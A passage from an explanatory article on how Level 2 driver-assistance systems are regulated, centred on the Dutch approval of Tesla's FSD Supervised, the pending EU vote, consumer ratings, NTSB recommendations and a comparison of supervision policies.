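European law still mostly assumes that the car drives and the person supervises. UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which correspond to Level 2. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that these systems give sustained help in controlling the car's motion without taking over the whole driving task. The driver stays responsible and must monitor the surroundings and the system's performance, and intervene when necessary. The car must monitor the driver's engagement and escalate its warnings if the driver doesn't respond.

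So the regulation requires the car to check that the driver is watching, but it cannot guarantee that a watching driver will know when to act. The regulation also places limits on the car. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argues that it forbids a function that lets the driver set a speed above the speed limit, according to Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026).

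### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's system for use in the Netherlands, the first such approval in Europe. European authorities must approve a system before anyone can use it, whereas in the United States makers certify their own cars and regulators check them afterwards.

The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) describes this as an approval under Regulation 171, with more than 400 requirements to meet. For things the system does that the regulation doesn't yet allow, RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, an exemption for new technology that existing rules don't fully cover. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC objected that the system appeared to go beyond even the next planned expansion of Regulation 171.

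RDW examined FSD Supervised for over 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe, and compared test vehicles running the system with recent Teslas that didn't have it.

Independent researchers described the safety statistics Tesla supplied as misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said its own experts had checked how Tesla collected and analysed the data. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because RDW has not published its test results and says some of the information is commercially sensitive.

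RDW first called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver so strictly, but later called it only "at least as safe". RDW did not claim either time that supervising the system is safer than driving by hand. The comparison with other Teslas comes closer to that claim, but if trained staff drove the test vehicles, it provides little evidence about ordinary owners.

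Experience since April gives some support. By the time of RDW's later explanation, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". At the rate Tesla reports for manual driving on European highways, we would expect about five major collisions over that distance, so having none would be meaningful. But RDW does not explain what counts as relevant, and drivers may be using the system on easier trips.

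RDW also warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so American reports of Teslas running red lights and American crash statistics do not establish how safe the Dutch version is. European evidence is still sparse, though a Belgian organisation reported in September that a car it tested repeatedly recognised 30 km/h signs and ignored them, according to Europa Press.

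### The vote in Brussels

SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) reports that eleven more countries, including Italy, Belgium and Finland, had recognised the Dutch approval by December 2026. Italy still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population.

Governments negotiated changes while Tesla waited for approval. Drivers could at first set the car to exceed the speed limit by as much as 50%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a cut to 10% in November. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* describes this as a compromise with Germany, which then promised its support. The stricter monitoring came in the same period. In the United States, Tesla has relaxed its reminders to drivers, according to UA.News. The contrast suggests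 that requiring approval in advance can improve supervision, at least in theory.

The committee of member states met in June and October without voting. It can next vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). France, which had raised concerns about speeding and attention, now intends to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before approval.

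If the committee votes no, RDW must withdraw its approval of Tesla's system within six months. If it votes yes, the Commission must start adapting Regulation 171 to accommodate the system, which would open the way for other makers. ETSC objects in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that a closed-door vote on one product thus becomes a major decision about all of them. The objection is fair whatever the car's merits, because the evidence that would justify the decision is not public.

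### Consumer tests and American recommendations

Outside Europe's approval system, much of the pressure on carmakers comes from bodies that cannot forbid anything.

| Body | What it asks for | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Good assistance matched by good driver engagement, plus emergency backup | Published grades | In use since 2020 |
| IIHS | Monitoring, alerts and safeguards against misuse | Published ratings | First ratings in March 2024 |
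| NTSB | Better monitors, compulsory safety features and speed limits for the automation | Recommendations | Issued in March 2026 |
| China's industry ministry | Minimum safety requirements for Level 2, including monitoring | Law, once in force | Draft of September 2025, meant to apply from 2027 |

Euro NCAP tests adaptive cruise control and lane centring together, as an "assisted mode". It limits the grade of a car that does a lot for the driver but little to keep the driver involved. In 2020 the Tesla Model 3 had some of the best assistance of the cars tested but received the second-lowest of four grades, because it scored poorly on driver engagement.

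The IIHS rates only the safeguards, not how well the car drives. It checks, for example, whether the monitor notices a driver looking away and whether the automation works with the seat belt undone. Of the first 14 systems, it rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Both organisations test whether the car responds properly to an inattentive driver. Neither measures whether real drivers then catch more of the car's mistakes, so a good rating is evidence that the alarm works well but not that people supervise the car well.

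Besides better monitors, the NTSB wants the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds for the automation, based on what the whole system can handle. For the two Fords, such a limit might have ruled out hands-free driving above the speed at which the cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles. The NTSB also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to reduce how far BlueCruise can exceed the speed limit.

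These requests apply to new cars, so existing owners would keep the old monitor. In 2020, the NTSB had asked NHTSA to develop standards for monitors and then require them. The NTSB judged NHTSA's response acceptable but replaced both requests in March 2026, with no requirement yet in place. It had also asked SAE International to help with the standards, and it closed that request without receiving a reply.

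China is moving towards binding rules. In April 2025, soon after a fatal crash involving a car with driver assistance, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems can do. The ministry released a draft standard in September.

### Share the driving, or leave the driver out

All these measures keep the driver as a supervisor and try to improve the supervision. The two alternatives are to have the driver keep driving, with automation as a backup, or to stop relying on the driver at all while the automation is on.

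A rough formula shows what each policy has to achieve. Dangerous errors that nobody corrects amount to:

Supervision: car's errors × share the driver misses

Backup: driver's errors × share the backup misses

No reliance on a driver: car's errors

Suppose that the car and the driver each make 10 dangerous errors per million miles, a figure invented for illustration. Suppose also that supervisors miss 28% of the car's errors, as in the Volvo experiments, and that an automated backup misses half of the driver's errors, about the share of rear-end crashes that automatic braking fails to prevent. A supervised car would then have 2.8 uncorrected errors per million miles, a driver with a backup would have 5, and a driverless car would have 10.

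Supervision comes out best here, which is the strongest argument for keeping it. Two imperfect checks can catch more errors than one good one. But the result depends on the 28% miss rate, which comes from people who had supervised for half an hour. If owners who have supervised for years miss 60%, supervision leaves 6 errors and the backup is better. To match supervision, the driverless car's software must make 72% fewer errors if people miss 28%, but only 40% fewer if they miss 60%.

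The best case for keeping the driver involved is that it uses people and machines for what each does well. Driving keeps a person attentive and in practice, while a computer can watch continuously for rare emergencies. Parts of the policy already work in millions of ordinary cars, as the figures for automatic braking show. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* adds that independent research has found no extra safety benefit from assisted driving beyond the crash-avoidance features that EU law already requires. The policy is less convenient, since the driver gets little rest on a long motorway trip. It also still relies on human drivers, some of whom drive drunk, speed or look at their phones. The evidence for the more ambitious versions is thin, and in Delft the backup took control from people who were trying to avoid a crash.

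If a system doesn't rely on the driver, nobody has to react within two seconds to a failure they couldn't predict. Responsibility is also clearer, because the company can't blame a person for not watching. Waymo's record suggests that this approach can work, though Waymo did the analysis itself and runs its own fleet, with expensive sensors and staff to help stranded cars. The withdrawal of the BMW and Mercedes-Benz Level 3 systems suggests that the cost has so far been too high for private cars.

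A carmaker could use different policies in different conditions, taking full responsibility in motorway traffic jams and leaving the driver in active control everywhere else. Both policies would rule out the arrangement that now sells best, in which the car does nearly all the driving at high speed and relies on a driver whose hands are idle to catch what it misses.

Banning that arrangement would be a mistake if Tesla's figures are even roughly right, because some of the people who now supervise would crash more often if they drove manually. Under the Dutch approval, RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. If RDW published these reports with the distances driven on each type of road and in each kind of weather, independent researchers could test Tesla's figures by comparing supervised and manual driving in similar cars and conditions.
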